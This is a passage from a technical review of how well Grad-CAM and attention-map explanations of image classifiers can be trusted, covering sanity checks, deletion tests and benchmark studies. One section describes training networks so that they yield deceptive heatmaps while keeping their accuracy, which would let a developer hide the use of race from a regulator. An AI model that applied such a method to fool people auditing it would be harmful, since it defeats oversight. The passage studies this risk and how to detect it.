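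Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. The maps they produced for a picture of a bird hardly changed even after the researchers had randomised every layer of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Guided Grad-CAM has this problem because it takes its fine detail from Guided Backpropagation.

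A faithful map must pass this test, because a map that stays the same whatever the network has learned can't explain what it has learned. But a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong. In the earlier example with a fully connected layer, Grad-CAM's map peaked in a cell that the network multiplied by zero. Randomising the weights would usually change that map, so Grad-CAM would pass despite highlighting the wrong cell.

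Plain attention maps can't change at the first step of the weight test, which randomises the classifier. The classifier comes after the attention layers, so randomising it alters every class score but leaves the attention weights unchanged. This is expected, because plain attention maps are class-agnostic.

### Disputes over the randomisation results

The result of the test depends partly on the pictures. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a standard picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. Maps from an untrained network and a trained one may therefore both highlight the digit, and so look similar even if the method works perfectly.

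Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network has to rely on a part of the image that an untrained network wouldn't favor. In one task, they placed two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only one determining the label. They trained a ResNet-18 to about 77% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso in the trained network but both photographs in an untrained one, so it passed this test. Yona and Greenfeld show examples rather than measurements, and they didn't test Grad-CAM. Their experiments show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but not that it does so reliably on ordinary photographs.

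Test results also depend on the kind of data. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that maps for text changed more under randomisation than maps for images. They studied Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline. For images, this multiplication copies the picture's outlines into the map. Without the multiplication, the similarity between the maps before and after randomisation fell by almost half.

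A correct map can also stay the same when the weights are randomised. Grad-CAM is exact for the network in the first worked example, where the two channels had weights of 2 and −1 and the final map was [[1, 0], [0, 0.5]]. Any other positive weight for A1 and negative weight for A2 would give the same map, because ReLU removes the cells where A2 is active and normalisation removes the scale of A1. If random weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, the map will be unchanged a quarter of the time.

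Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identify similar effects in large networks. Randomising the top layers leaves the feature maps below them intact, and places with strong activations will probably still contribute strongly to the output. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry the signal around a randomised layer. When the researchers randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained clearly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should also have stayed similar.

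They also criticise one of the measures Adebayo and colleagues used to compare maps, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of corresponding patches in two images. The pattern term depends on the covariance between the patches, which is zero on average for unrelated noise, so a method that produced pure noise would get a nearly perfect score on the test. Noisy gradient maps benefit from the same effect, while smooth maps are at a disadvantage. By SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed, so its pass depends on the other comparisons.

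*qZACH-ViT*, a 2026 paper on explaining vision transformers, shows how much the choice of measure matters. The table gives its results for 28 pictures after complete randomisation. Cosine similarity compares two maps as lists of numbers and is 1 if the lists are proportional. The last column gives the share of the brightest tenth of patches that stayed the same, which would be about 0.10 by chance.

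| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of brightest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on patch tokens | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

Gradient-weighted rollout didn't change at all by cosine similarity, but the ranking of its values was unrelated to the original by rank correlation. This happens when a map's values are nearly uniform. For example, [1, 0.9] and [0.9, 1] have a cosine similarity of 0.99 even though their rankings are reversed.

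*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two fixes. The first averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before comparing them, so that noisy methods lose their advantage. The second randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes, instead of comparing two maps. No method was consistently best on this second test across networks and datasets. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the original test but leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism.

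Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should be used only to check whether randomisation affects a map, and that it can't rank the methods that pass. In their comparison on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, Guided Backpropagation did much worse than plain gradients under randomisation. But when they blurred the regions that each map ranked highest, the regions from Guided Backpropagation mattered more to the prediction than those from plain gradients.

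### Deleting and restoring pixels

Deletion tests remove pixels from an image in the order the heatmap ranks them, and insertion tests add them to an empty image in the same order. A good ranking should give a small area under the probability curve for deletion and a large one for insertion. *RISE* (2018) popularised both tests, and Hundal and colleagues used them to check CAMAL's heatmaps.

In the toy boat network, the boat score of 7 came from the two water cells (3 each) and the upper right cell (1), which contained the boat. The table compares three rankings. For simplicity, it uses the class score divided by 7 instead of a probability, and removing a cell means setting its activations to zero.

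| Basis of the ranking | Order of cells | Class score during deletion | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the score | Lower left, lower right, upper right, upper left | 7, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Boat, then water, then sky | Upper right, lower left, lower right, upper left | 7, 6, 3, 0, 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Total activity | Upper right, upper left, lower left, lower right | 7, 6, 6, 3, 0 | 0.66 | 0.34 |

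The faithful ranking scores best on both tests. A map that neatly marks the boat scores worse, which is the correct result for a network that relies on water.

In this network, the areas under the deletion and insertion curves always add up to 1 because the cells' contributions are additive. In other networks, the two tests can disagree. When the score saturates, so that either of two cells is enough for a full score, deleting the first cell doesn't lower the score even if the ranking is perfect, while inserting that cell alone gives the full score.

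The insertion and deletion tests also favor different kinds of maps. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) reports that blurring a heatmap improved its insertion score and worsened its deletion score. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found a similar pattern when it varied the grid size, with finer maps scoring better on deletion and coarser ones on insertion. Grad-CAM's coarse maps may therefore have an advantage on insertion that is unrelated to faithfulness. *Making Sense of Dependence* recommends deletion because its first steps stay close to the real picture, while insertion begins with an empty one.

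Both tests use only the order in which a map ranks the pixels. A map that gives two pixels values of 1 and 0.99 gets the same score as one that gives them 1 and 0.01, as long as the overall order is the same. A good score therefore shows that the map ranks influential pixels highly, but not that the differences in brightness mean anything.

### What to put in place of the pixels

A network needs a number for every pixel, so "removing" one means replacing it with something else, which can mislead the network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), describes a case in which researchers blanked out regions of a photograph of a flatworm. A ResNet-50 classified the result as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which regions were removed. The probability of "flatworm" fell partly because the blank squares formed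 a new pattern. A vision transformer kept its original answer or gave one that fitted the remaining picture.

A deletion test can make a random ranking look better than a real one. Random deletion scatters blank patches across the picture, while deletion guided by a heatmap usually removes one connected area. If the scattered patches disrupt the network's prediction more, the probability falls faster for the random ranking, even though that ranking contains no information about the network.

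Other replacements also cause problems. Blurring avoids hard edges but preserves colour, so a blurred patch of sea is still blue and may still count as evidence for "boat". Inpainting, which fills the gap with plausible content, could replace the missing sea with more sea, leaving a natural-looking picture that still contains the evidence. Mucsányi and colleagues consider both methods good candidates but warn that the result can also depend on the kind of blur or inpainting used.

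### Seven heatmap methods on breast MRI scans

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the replacement matters. They trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion, and tested seven heatmap methods on 116 scans. They replaced patches with a very dark value, a very bright value or the scan's own minimum. They also tried attention masking, which stops the attention layers from using a patch. The table shows the deletion areas for some of the methods; lower areas are better. Grad-SAM weights attention by class gradients.

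| Ranking of patches | Black | White | Scan's minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every ranking scored about the same, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than chance. All the scores were close to one third, the average confidence over three classes when a network gives the same output for every scan. A few black patches were apparently enough to make the rest of the scan irrelevant to the output. With attention masking, the same heatmaps did clearly better than a random order.

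Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout were the top two methods with every replacement, but their order varied and their confidence intervals overlapped. The study therefore supports ranking both above the other methods on this task, but not ranking one of them above the other.

Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled option because it removes a patch completely. But it works only in networks with attention layers, and masking a patch gives the other patches more attention weight.

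The researchers also examined whether comparing class-specific maps with class-agnostic ones is fair. The deletion test tracks confidence in one class, which gives class-specific maps an advantage. To separate this advantage from the other differences between the methods, they made class-agnostic versions of the gradient-based maps by averaging them over the three classes. The table shows the deletion areas with attention masking.

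| Method | Class-specific | Class-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Last layer's attention | – | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 |

In its usual form, Grad-CAM clearly outperformed plain attention, but an averaged version without class information did worse. This may be partly because the researchers' method of averaging also ignored the signs of the gradients. For someone who wants to know why the network chose "malignant", Grad-CAM's use of class information is an advantage rather than a flaw in the comparison. But Grad-CAM's better score doesn't show that attention maps are worse at finding the regions that matter to the network in general.

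The network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, since a heatmap should be faithful to an inaccurate network too, but the rankings may differ for a more accurate one. The study also covers only one network and one task.

### Retraining after removal

When accuracy falls after pixels are deleted, the cause may be the missing information or the unfamiliar look of the altered picture. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove and retrain (ROAR) to separate these causes. ROAR ranks the pixels of every picture with the heatmap method, replaces the highest-ranked share with a fixed value, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered pictures. The paper repeats the training five times for each method and each share of removed pixels. Because the new networks are trained on pictures with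 blank areas, a large fall in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels contained useful information.

If accuracy doesn't fall, the removed pixels may have been uninformative, or other pixels may contain the same information. Suppose a network recognises boats by the water. A faithful heatmap highlights the water, and the test removes it from every picture. A new network trained on the altered pictures can learn to recognise hulls instead and may be just as accurate. The heatmap would then get a poor score even though it correctly identified what the original network used.

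ROAR measures how much information about the label the removed pixels contained, not what a particular network relied on. It also can't evaluate the heatmap of a single picture, and it needs many rounds of training.

The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a heatmap outlines boats accurately, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a boat-shaped hole, from which the new network can recognise the class. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes how concerns about fixed replacement values led to ROAD (remove and debias), which instead blends removed pixels with their surroundings and adds some noise. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that both ROAR and ROAD give better scores to blurry heatmaps. This matters especially for comparisons that include Grad-CAM, whose maps are always blurry after enlargement.

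### Pointing games and object masks

In the pointing game, a common localization test, a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies on an object of the right class. The final score is the share of hits, averaged over the classes. Other localization tests measure how much the map overlaps with the object's outline or a box around it.

These tests require little computation and leave the picture unchanged, so they avoid the problem of unfamiliar inputs. But a faithful map scores badly on them if the network relies on the background. Mucsányi and colleagues attribute this to the tests' design, because the correct answer depends only on the picture and its label, not on the network.

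A method can also score well without using the network at all. In a dataset where the main object is usually near the centre, a map that always highlights the middle of the picture would score a hit on most images in the pointing game.

Overlap scores also penalise a faithful map when the network relies on only part of the object, as in the example of the sofa recognised by one armrest, although the same map would score a hit in the pointing game. Localization tests are appropriate for finding objects, but using them to test an explanation first requires evidence that the network relies on the object, and evidence of how much of the object it uses.

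### Planting the evidence

Researchers can provide that evidence by building a dataset in which only one region of each image helps identify its class. Domeniconi and colleagues placed coloured circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Every class had the same range of backgrounds, so a network couldn't use the background to tell the classes apart. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy, so they must have used the shapes.

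The researchers used these pictures to evaluate the faithfulness tests. They computed heatmaps with ten methods, measured how well each map matched the shape, and checked which of the usual scores agreed with that measurement. They also tried trivial maps that did not depend on the network.

The least reliable score was Average Drop, which many papers on class activation mapping use. It multiplies the picture by the heatmap and measures how much the probability of the class falls. A map with a value of 1 everywhere leaves the picture unchanged and gets a perfect score. To exclude such maps, an earlier combined score called ADCC also considers how much of the picture a map highlights and how similar the map stays when recomputed on the masked picture. But a map with a value of 0.5 almost everywhere also scored well on ADCC, because networks can usually still recognise the darkened picture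 and the map counts as highlighting only half of it.

ROAD gave all the trivial maps low scores. Domeniconi and colleagues used a version that needs no retraining. It removes the highest-ranked pixels from one copy of the picture and the lowest-ranked from another. The score is the difference between the network's probabilities for the two copies, averaged over several amounts of removal. Like deletion, ROAD ignores brightness values. When the researchers raised every value in one heatmap to the power of 1/8, almost the whole picture lit up, but the ROAD score stayed at 0.71.

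They therefore propose ARCC, which replaces Average Drop in the combined score with ROAD. It takes the harmonic mean of its three parts, so one bad result lowers the score sharply even when the other two are good. For example, parts of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25. ARCC agreed best with the true regions in the pictures of shapes. It did about as well as ROAD alone on a second artificial dataset, FunnyBirds, which consists of computer-generated birds with removable parts.

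ARCC's lead may be partly due to the test images. ARCC gives better scores to maps that highlight a small area, and many of the shapes were small. If a network relied on a wide stretch of sea, a correct map would be large and would lose points for its size. The true regions are also partly an assumption, because a network might tell a triangle from a circle by one corner. If that corner made up a quarter of the triangle, a faithful map would have a similarity of only 0.5 to the full shape on the measure that Domeniconi and colleagues used.

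Mucsányi and colleagues describe another test, in which researchers wrote captions such as "cucumber" onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and controlled how often the captions were wrong. If the captions don't help predict the class, relying on them doesn't make a network more accurate, so a heatmap that highlights them is suspect. If the captions are always right, the network could use either the caption or the object, and the data alone can't show which it learned to use. Researchers then have to test the network on pictures with false captions or none before using it to judge a heatmap.

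Cutting connections inside the network, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues did to create their dead zone, shows for certain which regions the network could not have used, but not which of the remaining regions it did use. Planting evidence is the most direct of these tests, but it relies on networks and pictures that researchers built for the purpose. A method that finds a coloured triangle may still fail when the evidence is a faint texture spread over half a scan.

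### Changing the map while keeping the predictions

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, showed that one can train a network to produce misleading heatmaps. They took three networks that had already learned to classify ImageNet pictures and trained them further with the loss

loss = classification loss + λ × difference from the desired heatmap

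where λ controls the strength of the second term. They tried to make Grad-CAM highlight the frame of every picture, to darken the areas that were originally brightest, and to move the centre of the highlight. They also tried to swap the maps for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in pictures that contained both. The table shows how often the manipulation succeeded on new pictures, by thresholds that the researchers chose.

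| Aim | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight the frame | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| Darken the brightest areas | 96.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Move the centre | 81.0% | 67.3% | 72.7% |
| Swap: map for elephant | 1.0% | 76.0% | 4.0% |
| Swap: map for fire truck | 70.0% | 87.5% | 0% |

The accuracy of the top prediction fell by only 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points. Grad-CAM had passed the randomisation tests, so passing them does not protect a method against this.

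The new maps could have been correct if the extra training had changed what the networks relied on. Heo and colleagues checked this for the DenseNet they had trained to darken the brightest areas of its heatmaps. Removing regions in the order given by the original network's heatmap affected both networks almost equally, so the manipulated network still relied on much the same regions. Removing them in the order given by the manipulated network's new heatmap had less effect than removing them at random.

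This works even on a ResNet-50, where Grad-CAM shows exactly what each final cell contributes to the class score, because a contribution to the score need not affect the classification. Suppose someone adds a channel to the toy boat network that is active only in the upper left cell, with an activation of 40, and gives it a weight of 1 for every class. The channel's mean is 10, so it adds 10 to every class score, raising "boat" from 7 to 17 and "surfboard" from 6 to 16. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so all the probabilities stay the same. The upper left cell now contributes 10 points to "boat" and each water cell 3, so the heatmap peaks on a patch of sky. Heo and colleagues don't establish that this happened in their networks. A manipulated network could also move information about the object into cells near the frame.

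These experiments show that accurate predictions are no evidence that a heatmap is faithful, since networks with nearly the same accuracy can have completely different heatmaps. Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment with alternative attention weights supports the same conclusion for attention. The heatmap experiments don't show that an ordinary network's map is wrong, because ordinary training contains no term that pushes the map away from the evidence. But ordinary training also contains no term that directly removes contributions shared by all classes, so some of them may arise unintentionally. Computing the map from the difference between two class scores cancels them.

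Manipulation is a practical risk when a network's developer has something to hide. Heo and colleagues imagine a company that conceals a network's use of race from a regulator, and they argue that the regulator couldn't detect this without the original network or its training data. In their tests, small random changes to the weights didn't expose the manipulation. Their other results suggest that detection is sometimes possible. When they removed image regions in the order given by the DenseNet's false heatmap, it did worse than a random ranking, and a regulator could run that test on the manipulated network alone. A second heatmap method may also give a different result. When the researchers made Grad-CAM highlight the frame in ResNet-50, layer-wise relevance propagation did so for only 0.8% of pictures. But a developer who expected this check could train the network to produce misleading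 heatmaps with both methods.

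## Grad-CAM and attention maps compared across architectures

Grad-CAM suits networks that end in a spatial grid, and rollout suits networks with a class token, so most comparisons of the two methods also compare two different networks. In a large 2026 benchmark of both methods on one standard vision transformer, Grad-CAM located objects far better than rollout, but in a 2026 study of industrial inspection, rollout did far better on a deletion test. Both results depend partly on what the researchers chose to measure, and neither shows which method is more faithful.

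### Locating objects with eight networks

Nishankar and colleagues applied 13 heatmap methods to publicly available versions of eight networks. They ran every test on the same 1,000 pictures from ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet photographs with exact outlines of the objects. Each heatmap explained the class the network predicted.

The table shows three scores for Grad-CAM. The first is the share of pictures in which the map's brightest pixel lay inside a box around the object, and the second is the share of the map's total brightness inside the object's exact outline. The third, sensitivity, measures how much the map changes when the picture changes slightly, so lower values mean more stable maps.

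| Network | Type | Peak inside box | Brightness on object | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 98% | 58% | 0.27 |
| ViT-B/16 | Standard vision transformer | 93% | 56% | 1.94 |
| Swin-B | Attention within windows | 100% | 51% | 0.20 |
| PVT-v2 | Attention to a reduced grid | 84% | 43% | 0.18 |
| MaxViT-S | Attention within windows and across the picture | 100% | 60% | 0.29 |
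| MobileViT-v2 | Convolutions and attention | 100% | 55% | 0.21 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Attention without softmax | 70% | 39% | 1.19 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Attention without softmax | 55% | 27% | 1.70 |
| Random point or map | – | 61% | 18% | – |

The box test is easy to pass because the box covers 59% of the average picture. The perfect score on Swin-B means only that the peak always fell within a large area, usually in the middle. Against the exact outlines, none of the six methods tested put more than 60% of its brightness on the object. VarGrad, which measures how much the pixel gradients vary when noise is added, equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

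Part of Grad-CAM's shortfall comes from its coarse grid. Suppose an object fills exactly 3×3 cells of a 7×7 grid, which is about the average size in this set, and the map is bright in those cells and zero elsewhere. Bilinear enlargement still spreads 16% of the brightness beyond the object. If the object fills only one cell, 44% spreads beyond it.

The averaging error can't explain the remaining brightness on ResNet-50 or Swin-B, since both networks average their final grid and apply one linear layer. That brightness may mark surroundings the network used, or background cells that hold information about the object. The localization scores don't distinguish between these cases. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) describes a more extreme case: networks classified pituitary tumours with more than 94% accuracy, but Grad-CAM's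 peak lay on the tumour less than 13% of the time. The paper leaves open whether the networks used features outside the tumour.

### How much the readout explains

Some of the differences come from how a network turns its final features into class scores. Rollout requires a class token, so Nishankar and colleagues could compute it only for ViT-B/16, the one network on which they compared it directly with Grad-CAM.

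Nishankar and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT to the way the network's attention spreads information across the cells. As evidence, they report that over 20 pictures, the strength of the final features varied about half as much from place to place in EfficientViT as in Swin. The readout doesn't explain the failure, since EfficientViT's final grid is the same size as Swin's.

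Global attention also seems to make Grad-CAM++ less reliable. Its peak lay in the box for 97% of pictures on ResNet-50 but only 49% on ViT-B/16. The method divides by a quantity that can come close to zero, a weakness Lerma and Lucas had found in VGG-16. Nishankar and colleagues argue that this happens more often when every token influences every other. In a check on 100 pictures, Grad-CAM++ had a median sensitivity of 2.0 on ViT-B/16, but its sensitivity reached 523 on one picture. On MaxViT-S it produced no usable map for 78 of the 100. On Swin-B, where attention stays within windows, it was as stable as Grad-CAM.

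The researchers ranked the methods by the box test on each network and compared the rankings to see whether methods that do well on one network also do well on others. The average correlation between two networks was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. It was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. A good result on ResNet-50 is therefore weak evidence that a method will locate objects well on a transformer.

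The box test may have lowered these correlations. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods scored at least 92%, so differences of a few percentage points decided most of their ranks. But the largest changes, such as Grad-CAM's fall from 98% to 55%, are too big to explain this way.

### Rollout's stability

On ViT-B/16, rollout's peak lay in the box for 64% of pictures, barely more often than a random point would. Its sensitivity was 0.090, against 1.939 for Grad-CAM, so it looks more than 20 times as stable.

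Rollout's maps are this stable partly because they are nearly flat. A completely uniform map would never change, but it would also explain nothing. On a scale of concentration from 0 to 1, Rollout's maps scored 0.126, compared with 0.706 for Grad-CAM.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. When Nishankar and colleagues recomputed Grad-CAM with their own code on 100 pictures, its average sensitivity on the same network was 0.27 instead of 1.94. They attribute the difference to the software and the choice of layer. Using the lower figure, rollout was about three times as stable as Grad-CAM.

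### Faithfulness scores close to zero

The benchmark provides little evidence about faithfulness, although the researchers measured it in two ways. For the first measure, faithfulness correlation, they altered 224 randomly chosen pixels, recorded the change in the network's output, and repeated this 20 times per picture. If the map is faithful, the output should change most when the altered pixels are bright in the heatmap. The average correlations for all methods and networks were between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test showed no consistent differences between the methods (p = 0.57).

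These settings made a clear result unlikely. The 224 pixels are less than half a percent of the picture, so altering them probably has little effect on the output. A correlation computed from twenty pairs of unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.23, almost exactly the spread the researchers found between pictures. The result therefore doesn't show that the methods are equally faithful or equally unfaithful.

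The second measure, faithfulness estimate, hides successive groups of 448 pixels and compares their brightness in the map with the change in the output. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50, 0.013 on ViT-B/16 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S. Rollout scored −0.120 on ViT-B/16. A negative score means that hiding brighter pixels tended to change the output less. Differences between methods were not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055). That test excluded rollout because rollout had scores for only one network.

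The networks also vary in size, from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, which could explain some of the differences between architectures. Nishankar and colleagues used a single random seed and didn't break down the results by class.

### Rollout and Grad-CAM on wafer maps

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) proposed in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* that a heatmap is more faithful when its method matches how the network reaches its decision. On this view, rollout has an advantage because it uses the attention weights that carry information to the class token, while Grad-CAM reconstructs importance from gradients.

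They tested this on wafer maps, which mark each chip on a silicon wafer as having passed or failed inspection. The networks had to recognise the pattern of failures, such as a ring or a scratch, in 64×64-pixel images. The researchers trained each of four networks three times. They used rollout for ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, and Grad-CAM for the other three.

In a deletion test that replaced pixels with zero, a lower area under the curve is better. The average area was 0.211 for rollout on ViT-Tiny. For Grad-CAM, it was 0.432 on Swin-Tiny, 0.495 on a ResNet-18 with CBAM, and 0.525 on DenseNet-121. Rollout had the lowest area for eight of the nine classes. The table adds comparisons from one training run per network.

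| Network and method | Heatmap, zero fill | Random order, zero fill | RISE, zero fill | Heatmap, blurred fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

Removing pixels in random order gave about the same score on all four networks, so the result isn't simply due to ViT-Tiny's confidence falling faster whenever pixels are removed. ViT-Tiny's lower accuracy doesn't seem to explain the result either, because rollout still scored best when Jia and colleagues looked only at the 140 wafers that all four networks had classified correctly.

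The researchers took the ResNet-18's Grad-CAM map after the last CBAM module, so the map includes the effect of CBAM's attention weights. But they displayed the weights themselves only as pictures and never ran the deletion test on them, so the ResNet-18 results don't show how well the weights explain a network.

### Four cells against 256

The network, the explanation method and the resolution of the map all changed together in this comparison. Swin-Tiny's final grid had only 2×2 cells, because the network shrinks a picture by a factor of 32. The standard versions of ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 shrink pictures by the same factor. ViT-Tiny divided the wafer into 16×16 patches.

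A map made from four numbers can't single out a scratch or a small cluster of failed chips, even if all four numbers are correct. As expected from such a grid, the ResNet-18's Grad-CAM maps showed almost the same blob in the upper left corner for every class. The gap between 0.211 and 0.495 is therefore poor evidence that attention is more faithful than Grad-CAM. A fairer test would use larger images or take the Grad-CAM map from an earlier layer with more cells.

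Jia and colleagues argue that resolution isn't the explanation, because Grad-CAM also did badly on ViT-Tiny, with a deletion area of 0.492. This would be the most useful comparison in the study, since it keeps the network and the patches the same, but they applied Grad-CAM to the last transformer layer, and the example they show is blank. They consider this normal for a non-convolutional network. A more likely reason is that patch tokens have zero gradients after the last attention step, as in ViT-B/16. *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization*, part of the documentation for the software package MMPretrain, warns against using the last attention block's output for this reason.

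A blank map orders the pixels arbitrarily in the deletion test, which is consistent with a score so close to the 0.480 for random deletion. The score probably reflects the choice of layer, so it is weak evidence of how Grad-CAM would do on ViT-Tiny if applied before the last attention step. The researchers also used this score to estimate that about 42% of rollout's advantage comes from using attention directly, which makes that estimate less reliable.

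Another comparison on ViT-Tiny is sounder because both maps use attention weights from the same network and the same 16×16 patches. The last layer's class-token attention had an average deletion area of 0.367, compared with 0.211 for full rollout, so following the weights through all the layers improved the ranking here.

### How the fill changed the order

With blurred fill instead of zeros, rollout lost its lead, and the ResNet-18 had the best score. Jia and colleagues attribute this to blurring replacing a failed chip with a mixture of its neighbours, which may also have failed, so a compact defect can survive. Zero fill erases the chip, because zero is the value of the empty background in a wafer map. Blurring therefore penalises maps that correctly concentrate on the defect. The researchers don't give scores for a random order with blurred fill, so it's unclear whether any of the four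 maps beat chance on that test.

The choice of fill also helps explain RISE's excellent scores. RISE averages thousands of random masks, weighting each by the network's confidence in the masked picture. RISE and the deletion test both set pixels to zero, so RISE directly measures the response that the test then scores. Even so, its scores show that all four networks depended on pixels that a heatmap could find. Grad-CAM missed those pixels on the three networks where the researchers relied on it. However, RISE had to run the network 4,000 times for each picture.

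The order changed again on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of products and materials with and without defects. For this test, the researchers started from networks already trained on ImageNet and used zero fill.

| Network and method | Deletion area | Deletion area for RISE | Overlap with defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.133 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.102 |
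| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.141 |
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.244 |

Of the four heatmaps, rollout overlapped best with the marked defects but had the worst deletion area.

Jia and colleagues suggest that the ImageNet training explains the difference, but other conditions also changed. The pictures measured 256×256 pixels, which gave Swin-Tiny a final grid of 8×8 cells instead of 2×2, so its Grad-CAM maps could show much more detail. The networks only had to tell defective items from good ones, and a blanked-out patch may look like a defect, which would keep the probability of "defective" high. The researchers also trained each network only once.

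Their original idea is still useful for deciding which methods suit a network. It is an open question whether a suitable method is also the more faithful one. Poolpol and colleagues used both Grad-CAM and attention maps to explain the same vision transformer on breast scans. Grad-CAM had better deletion scores, partly because it is class-specific.

### Does a more accurate network give better maps?

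In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) trained VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network, on each of ten sets of 80 ImageNet classes. They then selected three of the sets and examined each network at ten stages of its training on them. This gave 90 model states, with accuracies from about 10% to 80%.

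Göller and colleagues report in their abstract that explanations of the two more complex networks became more faithful as training progressed. This improvement was in the explanations produced by CRAFT, a method that breaks a network's activations down into recurring visual concepts and estimates how much each one matters. Grad-CAM's faithfulness showed no consistent trend with accuracy in any of the networks. However, they measured it with faithfulness correlation, which also did not distinguish between the methods in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, so a real trend may have gone undetected.

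The abstract also reports that sensitivity fell in the more complex networks, but in the detailed Grad-CAM results, ResNet-50's sensitivity rose strongly with accuracy, as VGG-16's did. ConvNeXt-Tiny's maps were the most stable and became only slightly more sensitive late in training. The maps of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 also became more concentrated as accuracy rose, which may have made them less stable, because a small shift changes a narrow highlight more than a broad one. The study doesn't include attention maps, but it shows that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a more reliable Grad-CAM map, even among convolutional networks.

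Panboonyuen (2026), in *Seeing Isn’t Always Believing*, compared Grad-CAM on four convolutional networks and the transformer ViT-B/16, using 1,190 lung CT images from 110 patients. The abstract states that Grad-CAM was much less faithful on the transformer, but the results section describes the transformer's maps as the most precise at locating tumours. The paper defines measures of localization, faithfulness and consistency but reports no values for them. Its conclusions about the maps are based on ten example images, and it doesn't specify which transformer layers were used to produce the maps.

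The study therefore can't show whether Grad-CAM works better on convolutional networks or transformers, but its examples can suggest what to investigate. The maps for DenseNet-161 often highlighted the edges of the scan, which Panboonyuen takes as a sign that the network relied on something other than the disease. Covering the edges and running the network again would test this.

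## Whether heatmaps help people find a model's errors

Even a faithful heatmap can expose an error only if the person looking at it notices something is wrong. Researchers have found faults in networks this way, but in controlled studies heatmaps helped people with some tasks and not others. Few studies have tested attention maps on people.

### Doctors, nurses and hairstyles

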